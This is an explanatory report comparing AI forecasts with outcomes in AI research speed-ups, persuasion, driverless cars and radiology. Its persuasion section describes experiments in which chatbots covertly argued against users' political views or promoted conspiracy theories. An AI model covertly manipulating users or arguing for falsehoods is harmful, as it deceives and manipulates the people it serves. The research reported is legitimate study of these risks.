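Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They took METR's estimate to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast (1 plus 80% of the extra 0.9 in METR's index). Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive, their August model had given a less than 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

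Speeding up overall AI progress by a factor of 1.7 requires much more than making researchers work 1.7 times as fast. Research also depends on experiments, and faster researchers still have to wait for the same chips to run them. AI therefore has to make researchers several times more productive or help them choose much better experiments.

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
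|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The last revision is larger than it looks, because the new forecast is for a harder milestone. In August Lifland gave the automated coder an even chance of arriving by January 2030. Three months later he expected the superhuman researcher, which normally comes after the coder, more than two years before that date.

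The new forecast draws on several calculations.

| Method | Date for the superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| August model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in AI's research taste, continued in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in uplift for each point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Growth in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | late 2027 |
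| Growth in the uplift that staff report | mid-2028 |

(Research taste is skill at choosing which experiments to run.) The earliest date is probably the least reliable, because it comes from the few simulations that happened to match METR's figure. Those simulations used combinations of inputs that the forecasters had thought very unlikely in August.

When something happens that a model gave a 4% chance, either the model or the measurement may be wrong. Someone who fully trusted the August model would have started with a 4% probability that the speed-up was 1.7 or more. If they thought METR was five times as likely to report what it did with such a speed-up as without one, they should have raised that probability to about 17%. The forecasters went much further, which makes sense only if they had stopped trusting their model. They had some reason to, because the high figure had some earlier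 support. thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 six weeks before METR's report. The two estimates weren't independent, though, since both used Anthropic's data.

### OpenAI's loss curve

Two weeks later, a second company, OpenAI, published evidence. *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. This loss is the same average of −ln p that the scaling laws predict. It fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a model that produced the company's mathematical breakthroughs. From GPT-3.5 to that model, the typical probability given to the correct next token rose from 37% to 47%.

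In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures for METR. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

OpenAI attributes the drop mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only a smaller part to automation, so the drop doesn't mean that AI has made its research seven times as fast. The company does say AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of its latest models. Similarly, gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled for two years to train larger base models, then fixed the problems and applied two years of human research all at once, with plenty of spare compute. If so, the steep line partly reflects OpenAI catching up, and it should flatten again.

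There are also doubts about the measurement. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that OpenAI changed how it cuts text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may affect the comparison. He also notes that GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4, which is nearly three years older. Over that period METR's time horizon rose 90-fold, from 4 minutes to about 6 hours. Almost all of that gain came from training that the loss doesn't measure, chiefly reinforcement learning. Jared Kaplan, who worked on the original scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, makes the same point about reinforcement learning. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) also includes Anthropic's own loss curve.

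The loss data therefore support the November forecast only indirectly. They show that an important part of AI training, which had barely improved at OpenAI for years, is improving quickly again, but they provide little evidence of how much of the work AI is doing.

### If the companies slow down

The August forecasts describe what would happen if AI developed as fast as is technically possible, and the November ones assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Both conditions may turn out not to hold. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow down. OpenAI published its loss curve partly to propose limits that companies would agree not to cross until they could better understand and monitor their models. Lifland and colleagues themselves want an industry-wide pause.

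Forecasters who want to warn about what will happen without a slowdown can reasonably leave one out, but readers can easily mistake the result for a prediction that already accounts for possible slowdowns. Suppose there is a 60% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody slows down, and a 25% chance of a slowdown long enough to push it into 2028 or later. The overall chance for 2027 is then 0.60 × 0.75, or 45%, which makes the event less likely than not. If the companies do slow down and 2027 passes without such a researcher, that alone won't show that the forecasters misjudged the technology.

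## Persuasion

The best-known forecasts about persuasion were that AI would become very good at changing people's minds before it became generally intelligent. Unlike the forecasts for software engineering, they didn't include a milestone or a median date. In 2026 researchers showed that AI can out-persuade champion debaters in a text conversation, but there is little sign so far that it can sway an election.

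### The early claim

In *Persuasion Tools*, Kokotajlo (2020) argued that the balance between AI persuasion tools and people's defences might shift heavily towards the tools before other kinds of transformative AI arrived. He had in mind tools such as chatbots that argue for an ideology, and "coaches" that follow a conversation and suggest what to say next. Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, wrote the essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, in November 2020, a few months after GPT-3 came out.

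One of Kokotajlo's reasons was that persuasion doesn't require general intelligence, since weak versions of most of these tools already existed. Language models were also improving faster than the rest of AI, and they could easily estimate a person's ideology, which gives developers a training target. Earlier propagandists had only slow, noisy evidence of what worked, whereas a system that talks to millions of people can learn continuously and could refine strategies that no human has the data to get right. Kokotajlo imagined a system that could predict which argument will fluster 90% of people in a demographic group, and when to change the subject so that half of them come round by the following week.

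He didn't expect this to drive the world mad. He thought progress would probably be gradual, defences would improve too, and public reasoning would get somewhat worse. He gave only a 5% chance that the problem was more important than AI alignment.

In a well-known post on 25 October 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted that AI would surpass humans at persuading people long before it surpassed them in general intelligence, and warned that this might have "some very strange outcomes". The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces the post. Altman gave no reasons for the prediction, no date by which it should come true and no way to test it.

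The opposing view is that people are hard to persuade. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) summarise this view in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. It holds that people aren't gullible and respond more to strong arguments than to weak ones, which may be why mass persuasion is so difficult. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, adds that getting someone's attention is harder than being persuasive once you have it. So an AI that argues brilliantly could still have little influence, because few people would listen.

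### The studies of 2025

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a review of seven early studies, from 2023 to 2025, that found AI about as persuasive as humans on average, though results varied widely between studies.

Two larger studies appeared in December 2025. One was published in *Nature*. Before the 2024 election, its researchers had more than 2,000 Americans chat with an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. About six minutes with the pro-Harris AI moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* puts this at roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements in the previous two elections. The researchers found shifts of up to 10 points in Canada and Poland. According to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), about one in 25 Americans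 changed how they said they would vote, and a third of the effect remained after a month.

The other study, in *Science*, tested 19 models on more than 42,000 people in Britain and found an average shift of around 10 points. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than single written messages. Simon notes that extra training for persuasion helped more than using a bigger model, and that telling the model to include many facts also helped. Tailoring the arguments to each person's attitudes and demographics made little difference.

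Neither study compared AI with expert human persuaders, so neither could show that AI was superhuman at persuasion. Beating advertisements is a lower standard, which newer models meet fairly reliably. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok was the least.

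### Against debaters and canvassers

In June 2026, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford compared AI with human experts at persuasion. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of its four experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI, and then rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

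The human persuaders had good reason to try hard. The 56 debaters, including four world champions, chose the issues and had three weeks' notice. They spent an average of eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Hackenburg and colleagues also picked the best of 1,154 ordinary people through a four-round tournament and hired 19 professional canvassers.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
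|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Champion-level debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row covers 43 of the debaters, who spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. Afterwards they used more facts, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

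These are group averages, but superhuman skill means beating the best individuals, so Hackenburg and colleagues estimated an effect for each persuader in the first two experiments. The highest was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI. The debaters averaged only about 18 conversations each in the first experiment, too few to measure one person's skill precisely, so the estimates could have missed an exceptional persuader. The sample also included no experienced politicians, negotiators or salespeople. Still, if many persuaders had been as good as the AI, some should have stood out among the 275 tested, and none did.

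The fourth experiment measured behaviour. People received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers' firm had raised money for that charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. In the original June paper, the AI was described as nearly three times as effective as the canvassers, and the revised figures given here put the ratio at 3.2.

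A pound is not much to give away, and AI doesn't always have this effect. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), 450 people decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to donate to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with a chatbot or another person, and knew which it was. Neither kind of discussion changed how much people gave. The sum was larger than in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, and the chatbot was there as an adviser, whereas theirs was told to win donations with facts about what each donation achieves.

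### An advantage in speed

The AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to short replies at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero.

The restriction also cut the number of factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. In *Just the Facts* (2026), asking an AI for shorter messages halved its word count but didn't detectably weaken its effect on belief in conspiracy theories. This is consistent with the earlier result, because the number of claims fell only by a third, from 26 to 18. If persuasion rises with the logarithm of the number of claims, as it roughly does in Hackenburg and colleagues' results, the expected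 loss is about 1.5 points, too small for that experiment to detect. When the AI had to argue without evidence, the effect shrank sharply.

The sceptics were right that people respond to reasons, but this also makes people vulnerable to a machine that can produce reasons so quickly. People in the British experiments mostly could not tell which claims were false. Costello and colleagues had models argue for or against a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans and found no consistent advantage for the truth. Telling the models to use only accurate information made them much worse at promoting conspiracy theories.

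Speed is a legitimate way to be superhuman, as it is for a chess program that calculates faster than a grandmaster. But relying on speed limits the result to text. Speaking a 294-word reply at an ordinary pace of 150 words a minute takes about two minutes, and few listeners would sit through several replies of that length. Nobody has yet run the same contest face to face.

### Lasting and covert influence

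In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 of the participants for their views again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI was still ahead by 1.5 points. People who had talked about Save the Children received another £1 after about four and a half months, and by then neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

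One conversation may be too little to persuade people. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether the effects of many small attempts add up. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

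Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The comparison doesn't show that hiding the purpose makes an argument weaker, because a chatbot that has to wait for the subject to come up gets few chances to argue, while an open conversation is entirely about it. But covert persuasion would also have to wait in practice to go unnoticed by users, so the small effect is probably realistic.

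A shift of 1 point could still matter if the owner of a popular chatbot caused it across a whole country. If 1% of voters switch sides, the margin between two candidates changes by 2 points, enough to decide a close election. But a chatbot with this effect would be far less persuasive than the systems Kokotajlo imagined, which would learn exactly how to manipulate each kind of person.

His expectation that defences would improve has some support. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, found that a short warning that ChatGPT was biased against a person's party made it 28% less persuasive. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that telling people a chatbot was trying to persuade them reduced its effect on all 60 issues tested, whereas just labelling it as AI did little. But such warnings don't eliminate AI's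 persuasive effect. A 28% cut to the 12.9-point effect in the debating experiments would leave 9.3 points, more than the debaters achieved before coaching.

### From conversations to votes

Tadepalli looked for signs that AI persuasion had worked in the American midterm elections of November 2026 and found almost none. Republicans bought about 90% of the $187 million of AI-generated advertising, yet Democrats in key races did about four points better than polls had predicted.

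The apparent failure of AI advertisements to sway the midterms is weak evidence about whether AI can persuade people in conversation. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the midterms* reports that many of the advertisements showed altered footage or scenes too absurd to believe. The advertisements tested AI's ability to make videos, and many other things influenced voters that autumn.

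Campaigns that used chatbots to text voters provide a better test. One Democratic firm told CBS News (*Campaign texts, now powered by AI*) that it had sent over 3 million messages, which led to about 35,000 conversations, or one for every 86 messages. If each conversation worked as well as those in the *Nature* study, where one American in 25 changed their stated vote, the messages would change about 1,400 votes, spread over many races. If two-thirds of the effect faded within a month, fewer than 500 would be left.

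AI may persuade voters more cheaply than traditional campaigning, even when the cost of reaching people is included. Simon cites an estimate from *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) that AI costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. That saving would interest campaigns, but it is modest for a technology that can out-argue world champions.

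By October 2025, Altman worried more about accidental persuasion by AI than about an intentional takeover, according to Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*. The experiments on policy and voting provide little evidence about accidental persuasion, since the researchers had instructed the models to persuade.

### Which forecast came true, and when?

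Altman was right about the order of events if he meant persuasion in a single text conversation. AI beat the best persuaders anyone had tested while it still fell short of general AI, let alone being superhuman at everything. If he meant lasting or covert influence, the measured effects are small, and if he meant power over society, AI doesn't have it yet.

Kokotajlo's cautious forecast of gradual progress and improving defences has held up well, but one of his reasons, that AI would win by learning what works on each kind of person, has not. The models that beat the debaters were ordinary commercial models instructed to provide information, and personalisation added little in the *Science* study.

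Any date for superhuman persuasion depends on a test that someone picks afterwards.

| Possible test | When AI passed it |
|---|---|
| Beats political advertisements in a short conversation | before the November 2024 election |
| Beats champion debaters by text | around November 2025, published in June 2026 |
| Beats them by text at human typing speed | not yet, since it only tied |
| Leads human persuaders months later | September 2026, by 1.5 points |
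| Visibly changes the result of a national election | no sign by November 2026 |

Even the clearest of these dates shows only when somebody ran the experiment, and the ability may have existed earlier. One of the models Hackenburg and colleagues used was ChatGPT-4o, which OpenAI first released in May 2024. If an early version could already beat champion debaters, superhuman persuasion arrived about seven months after Altman's post, and nobody noticed for two years. A forecaster could have avoided much of this uncertainty by specifying in 2023 who the human opponents would be, whether they would type or speak, and how long afterwards to measure the effect. Someone would also have had to run that contest on each new model. Go players and the organisers of CASP routinely did this in their fields, but nobody did it for persuasion.

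## Driving and radiology: systems that arrived later than forecast

AI has sometimes arrived much later than forecasters expected, most famously in driving and radiology. In 2012 Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said that ordinary people would be riding in self-driving cars within about five years. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. In 2026 people still drive nearly every car, and American hospitals are short of radiologists.

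Such a forecast could refer to the date when AI beats people on a benchmark, when it can do the whole job better than they can, or when its use becomes widespread. AlphaGo reached the first two at the same time because winning games is the whole job in Go. But a system that spots pneumonia on X-rays better than doctors may still be unable to do most of a radiologist's work.

### Forecasts for driverless cars

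Most of the famous forecasts came from executives whose companies were building the cars or planning to use them.

| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google | 2012 | ordinary people can ride in self-driving cars by about 2017 | a public service opened in Phoenix in 2020 |
| Chris Urmson, Google | 2015 | his son, then 11, won't need a driving licence in four and a half years | teenagers still needed one |
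| Ford | 2016 | mass-produced taxis without steering wheels in 2021 | Ford closed its self-driving venture in 2022 |
| John Zimmer, Lyft | 2016 | most Lyft rides are in self-driving cars by 2021 | almost none were |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | 2016 | a Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | no Tesla did |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | 2019 | over a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla's first robotaxi rides came in 2025 |

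Brin's forecast came closest. Google's project became a separate company, Waymo, which opened the Phoenix service three years after the date he gave. But the service was tiny. In 2020 it drove 74,000 miles without a driver (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*), about what a typical American driver covers in five or six years.

Researchers had less to sell and were more cautious. In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues found a median date of 2027 for AI to outperform people at driving a truck. Forecasts for this job varied unusually little by region. The median was 10 or 11 years for researchers who had studied in Asia or North America and 13 for those who had studied in Europe, whereas the regional medians for automating AI research ranged from 80 to 124 years.

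The 2027 date hasn't passed yet, and the test is demanding. In its survey, AI Impacts (2022) asked when truck driving would be "fully automatable" and told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. In 2025 the company Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with no human driving, but truckers also work on many other roads, secure loads and inspect their vehicles. Noahpinion remarks that few people expected AI to threaten mathematicians' jobs before truck drivers' jobs, and that long-distance trucking employs slightly more Americans than it did a decade ago.

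In late 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers about milestones including "Autonomous vehicles drive best" (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). The 23 who answered gave this milestone a median chance of 1% within one year and 20% within five. Also in 2019, Musk was promising a million robotaxis by 2020.

### Waymo's record on city streets

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, now leads the American robotaxi business. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that the company has over 4,000 cars in 15 cities, and Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that it provides more than 500,000 paid rides a week.

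By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in the five areas the company analyses. They had 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, whoever was at fault, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers. That is 82% fewer, or about 180 crashes over that distance instead of 1,020. Crashes that seriously injured or killed someone were reduced by 95%.

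The human rate is an estimate because drivers don't report every crash. Waymo starts with police reports from the same areas, leaves out freeway crashes, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It then assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that assumption, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction would still be large, at 74%.

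Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, checked the result another way, by reading companies' accounts of 736 crashes and judging whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, or 68% fewer per mile than human drivers. Crashes with injuries were 81% less frequent. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven little.

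Some of Waymo's advantage comes from empty cars, which have nobody inside to hurt, rather than from driving skill. About half the cars in those 64 crashes were empty. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that the company's cars drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger.

Critics cited by Infobae also object that Waymo compares new cars full of sensors with an average fleet that includes old ones. They think the result mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. However, when Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared injury claims in 2024, Waymo had about 90% fewer than recent models with human drivers, so automatic braking can't explain most of the difference.

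### Is Waymo superhuman?

These comparisons are with the average driver, which includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. Teoh and colleagues distinguish comparing a system with that average from asking how well a human could drive. To be superhuman in the sense that AlphaGo was, Waymo would have to drive better than the best human drivers.

The best drivers are hard to identify. Infobae reports an estimate that a person drives about 850,000 miles in a lifetime. Over that distance, someone with Waymo's crash rate would have 0.57 injury crashes on average and a 57% chance of having none. Someone who crashes three times as often would still have an 18% chance of having none. No human drives far enough to prove that they are as safe as Waymo, so researchers would have to compare Waymo with a group, such as experienced taxi drivers, instead of the best individual driver.

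The types of crash suggest that Waymo would do well. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have had about 404. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes are rear-end collisions, and the Waymo is usually the vehicle in front. In Teoh and colleagues' sample of two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars rear-ended another vehicle twice, and other drivers rear-ended them 13 times.

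Waymo does much worse when something unusual is happening on the road. Baron reports in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that the company had been aiming for freeways since Google started the project in 2009 and first offered rides on them in November 2025. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars drove into a closed construction zone near San Francisco. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that the construction-zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions, but California barred the cars from its freeways on 11 November as an "imminent hazard".

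Waymo had already recalled its cars in June for the same problem. The recall report described cars entering closed freeway work zones more than a dozen times (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the cars also passed stopped school buses, drove into flooded streets and shut down during a power cut.

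Thousands of cars that share the same software can all make the same mistake, as three did that day when they drove into a work zone. Most learner drivers would have known to stay out. In WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco says an automated vehicle can identify everything on the road but often "can't understand context". People drive into work zones too, and California acted on a pattern of incidents rather than a comparison of rates.

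Waymo is therefore probably superhuman at avoiding collisions on the city streets it serves, although nobody has tested it against the best drivers. It seems worse than an ordinary driver at understanding unfamiliar scenes. The 82% figure excludes freeways, so it doesn't show how safe Waymo's cars are there.

### Why driving took so long

Engineers can teach a car to handle ordinary traffic long before it can handle strange situations. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of strange situation that each come up once in 10 million miles on average. A human driver meets one of them about every 10,000 miles, or roughly once a year, and usually copes with common sense. A test fleet that has driven 10 million miles still hasn't met about 370 of the 1,000. After 50 million miles, it still hasn't met about seven. Engineers can simulate some of these situations, but only if they think of them. Each new setting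 also adds more. Before Waymo's freeway launch, its co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana said that "the edge cases are different" on freeways.

Mistakes in driving are also dangerous. AlphaGo Zero could lose millions of practice games without hurting anyone, but a car can't learn that way on a public road. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, and in 2023 a car from General Motors' subsidiary Cruise dragged a woman whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Teoh and colleagues say these crashes were enough to shut down both programmes. Freeway crashes can be even more severe, since a car at 65 miles an hour has nearly seven times the kinetic energy of one at 25. Mykel Kochenderfer of Stanford warned in IBTimes UK's *Waymo Driverless Taxis Now on Freeways* (2025) that an early freeway accident "could really delay" deployment.

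Companies also need to drive hundreds of millions of miles to show that their cars are safe. Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year, and about 39,000 people died on their roads in 2024, which is 13 deaths per billion miles. A fleet with that death rate would have a 5% chance of driving 230 million miles without a death. A company would have to drive that far with no deaths to be 95% confident that its cars kill fewer people per mile than human drivers do. If there were one death, the distance would rise to about 365 million miles.

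At its 2020 pace, Waymo would have needed about 3,000 years to drive 230 million miles. It now drives about 50 million miles a quarter and could cover that distance in little more than a year. Waymo keeps changing its software, so older miles are weaker evidence about its present cars. Because injuries are much more common than deaths, the company could show a reduction in injuries years earlier. It still hasn't driven enough to report fatal crashes separately, according to Clubic.

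Regulation explains less of the delay than people often assume. Arizona had allowed driverless cars with few rules since 2015, yet Waymo drove only those 74,000 miles there in 2020. California's November 2026 order applied only within the state, but Waymo also stopped its freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. If Waymo had trusted its cars on freeways, it would probably have kept offering those rides where it was allowed to.

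Regulators affect how fast a working service can spread. Infobae reports that some of the largest American cities remain reluctant to admit Waymo, partly over concerns about traffic disruption and driving jobs. Public accident reports can also make a service's safety record look worse as it grows. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reported that accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added cars, although its crash rate per mile was falling.

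### Hinton's forecast about radiologists

Hinton said in 2016 that it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this as a miss because the number of American radiologists grew from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. Those figures measure employment, but Hinton's forecast was about ability. He also said at the time that it might take ten years, which would make the deadline late 2026.

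Image models did well on single tasks within the five years Hinton had forecast. In 2017 a team at Stanford trained a network called CheXNet on about 100,000 chest X-rays. It scored 0.435 for pneumonia on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, while four radiologists averaged 0.387. In 2020 a Google system for breast screening outperformed six radiologists in a test on American scans.

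These tests left out much of what makes the work hard. The radiologists in the CheXNet comparison saw one image per patient, without the medical history they would normally have. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues found that pneumonia models often did worse on X-rays from hospitals they hadn't trained on. A radiologist also has to notice whatever is wrong, including rare conditions for which nobody has built a detector.

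General models may eventually solve that last problem, but in 2025 they were still behind radiologists. On a set of 50 difficult cases published that September, radiologists diagnosed 83% correctly, trainees 45% and GPT-5 30%. Newer models have probably closed some of this gap, since Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 51% two months later.

AI has made some radiologists much more productive. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, AI sorted breast scans by risk so that one radiologist, instead of the usual two, could read most of them. This cut the number of readings by 44%, and the radiologists found 29% more cancers. But researchers in Vancouver found in 2013 that radiologists spent only about 36% of their time reading images, and the rest on things like procedures, teaching and talking to other doctors. If AI did all the reading instantly and nothing else changed, hospitals would still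 need about 64% as many radiologists.

Demand for scans has also kept growing. In 2025 American training programmes offered a record number of places in diagnostic radiology, about 1,200, but hospitals still had a significant shortage of radiologists. The Ledger cites a projection that the supply of radiologists will be 26% higher in 2055 than in 2023 and that the shortage will persist.

Following Hinton's advice would therefore have been harmful. Training a radiologist takes about five years after medical school, so if programmes had stopped admitting people in 2017, the first missing group would have been the one due to finish in 2022. By the end of 2026 the country would have lost five groups of about 1,100, or some 5,500 radiologists, 15% of the 2023 workforce.

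### Were the forecasters wrong about ability or adoption?

Defenders of these forecasts often say that the technology arrived roughly on time, but that hospitals, regulators and customers were slow to use it. Readers can check this claim against the three dates.

| | Driving | Radiology |
|---|---|---|
| Better than people on a benchmark | by 2024, against average drivers on city streets | 2017 for pneumonia on single X-rays, 2020 for breast screening |
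| Superhuman in the whole job | not yet | not yet |
| Widespread use | not yet | as an assistant in some hospitals, but not as a replacement |

Slow adoption mostly fails to explain why the driving forecasts were missed. Musk's trip from Los Angeles to New York needed only one car to make one journey, with no customers or factory, yet it didn't happen. Waymo's freeway problems are also failures of ability. Fourteen years after Brin's forecast, no car can yet drive itself under all conditions, according to IIHS.

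The defence has worked better for city streets since about 2024. Waymo's cars have a strong safety record there, but at 50 million miles a quarter they cover only about one in 15,000 of the miles Americans drive. Expanding takes money, cars and permission from each new place. Ability still matters, though, because many trips use freeways. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University told the New York Times that airport trips are a large part of the value Waymo could unlock, and are much less pleasant without freeways.

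How accurate Hinton's radiology forecast was depends on what he meant. In 2025 he said he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. AI did become able to analyze a few kinds of image as he predicted, though hospitals have been slower to use the systems than he might have expected. But his advice to stop training radiologists made sense only if AI would soon do the whole job. Even without regulation, a hospital in 2021 couldn't have run its radiology department without radiologists, because no system could read all the scans or do the other two-thirds of the work.

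## Why some fields came early and others late

AI beat a top Go player about eight years earlier than some well-informed people expected. It still can't do a radiologist's whole job, although Hinton's advice implied that it would by about 2021. Forecasters can use the common explanation, that some fields suit computers and others don't, only if they can tell in advance which fields do.

The cases so far suggest that five conditions favour the early arrival of superhuman AI in a field: a computer can easily check whether an answer is right, developers have plenty of data or a simulation that generates more, failed attempts do little harm, the work involves no physical action, and companies invest heavily in it.

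| Field and test | Forecast date | Arrival date | Error in forecast | Checkable answers | Data or simulation | Cheap failures | No physical action | Heavy investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go: beat a top player | about 2024 | March 2016 | 8 years too late | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Protein shapes: match laboratory accuracy | 2060s | November 2020 | about 40 years too late | yes | yes | yes | yes | partly |
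| Contest mathematics: score 50% on MATH | June 2025 | June 2022 | 3 years too late | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Open problems: solve a Millennium problem | about 2037 | September 2026 | 11 years too late | yes | partly | yes | yes | yes |
| Persuasion: beat champion debaters by text | none | about November 2025 | unknown | no | partly | yes | yes | partly |
| Software engineering: automated coder | November 2027 | not yet | unknown | partly | yes | partly | yes | yes |
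| Driving: driverless rides for the public | about 2017 | 2020 | 3 years too early | partly | partly | no | no | yes |
| Radiology: do the whole job | 2021 | not yet | at least 5 years too early | partly | partly | no | partly | partly |

The forecasts come from Coulom and Bostrom for Go, the trend in CASP scores up to 2016 for proteins, Hypermind's forecasters for MATH, the LEAP panel for open problems, Kokotajlo in August 2026 for the automated coder, Brin for driving and Hinton for radiology. The tests vary a lot in difficulty, and scoring 50% on MATH is far from superhuman, so the direction of each error means more than its size. A different choice of forecaster would sometimes reverse the direction, as with Yamashita's forecast for Go, which was a year too early.

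Forecasters predicted dates that were too late for the four fields where answers could be checked, failures had minor consequences and no physical action was needed. They predicted dates that were too early for driving and radiology, where a mistake can kill someone. But eight cases are too few to tell which of the five conditions matters most, especially since physical work and failures with serious consequences usually go together.

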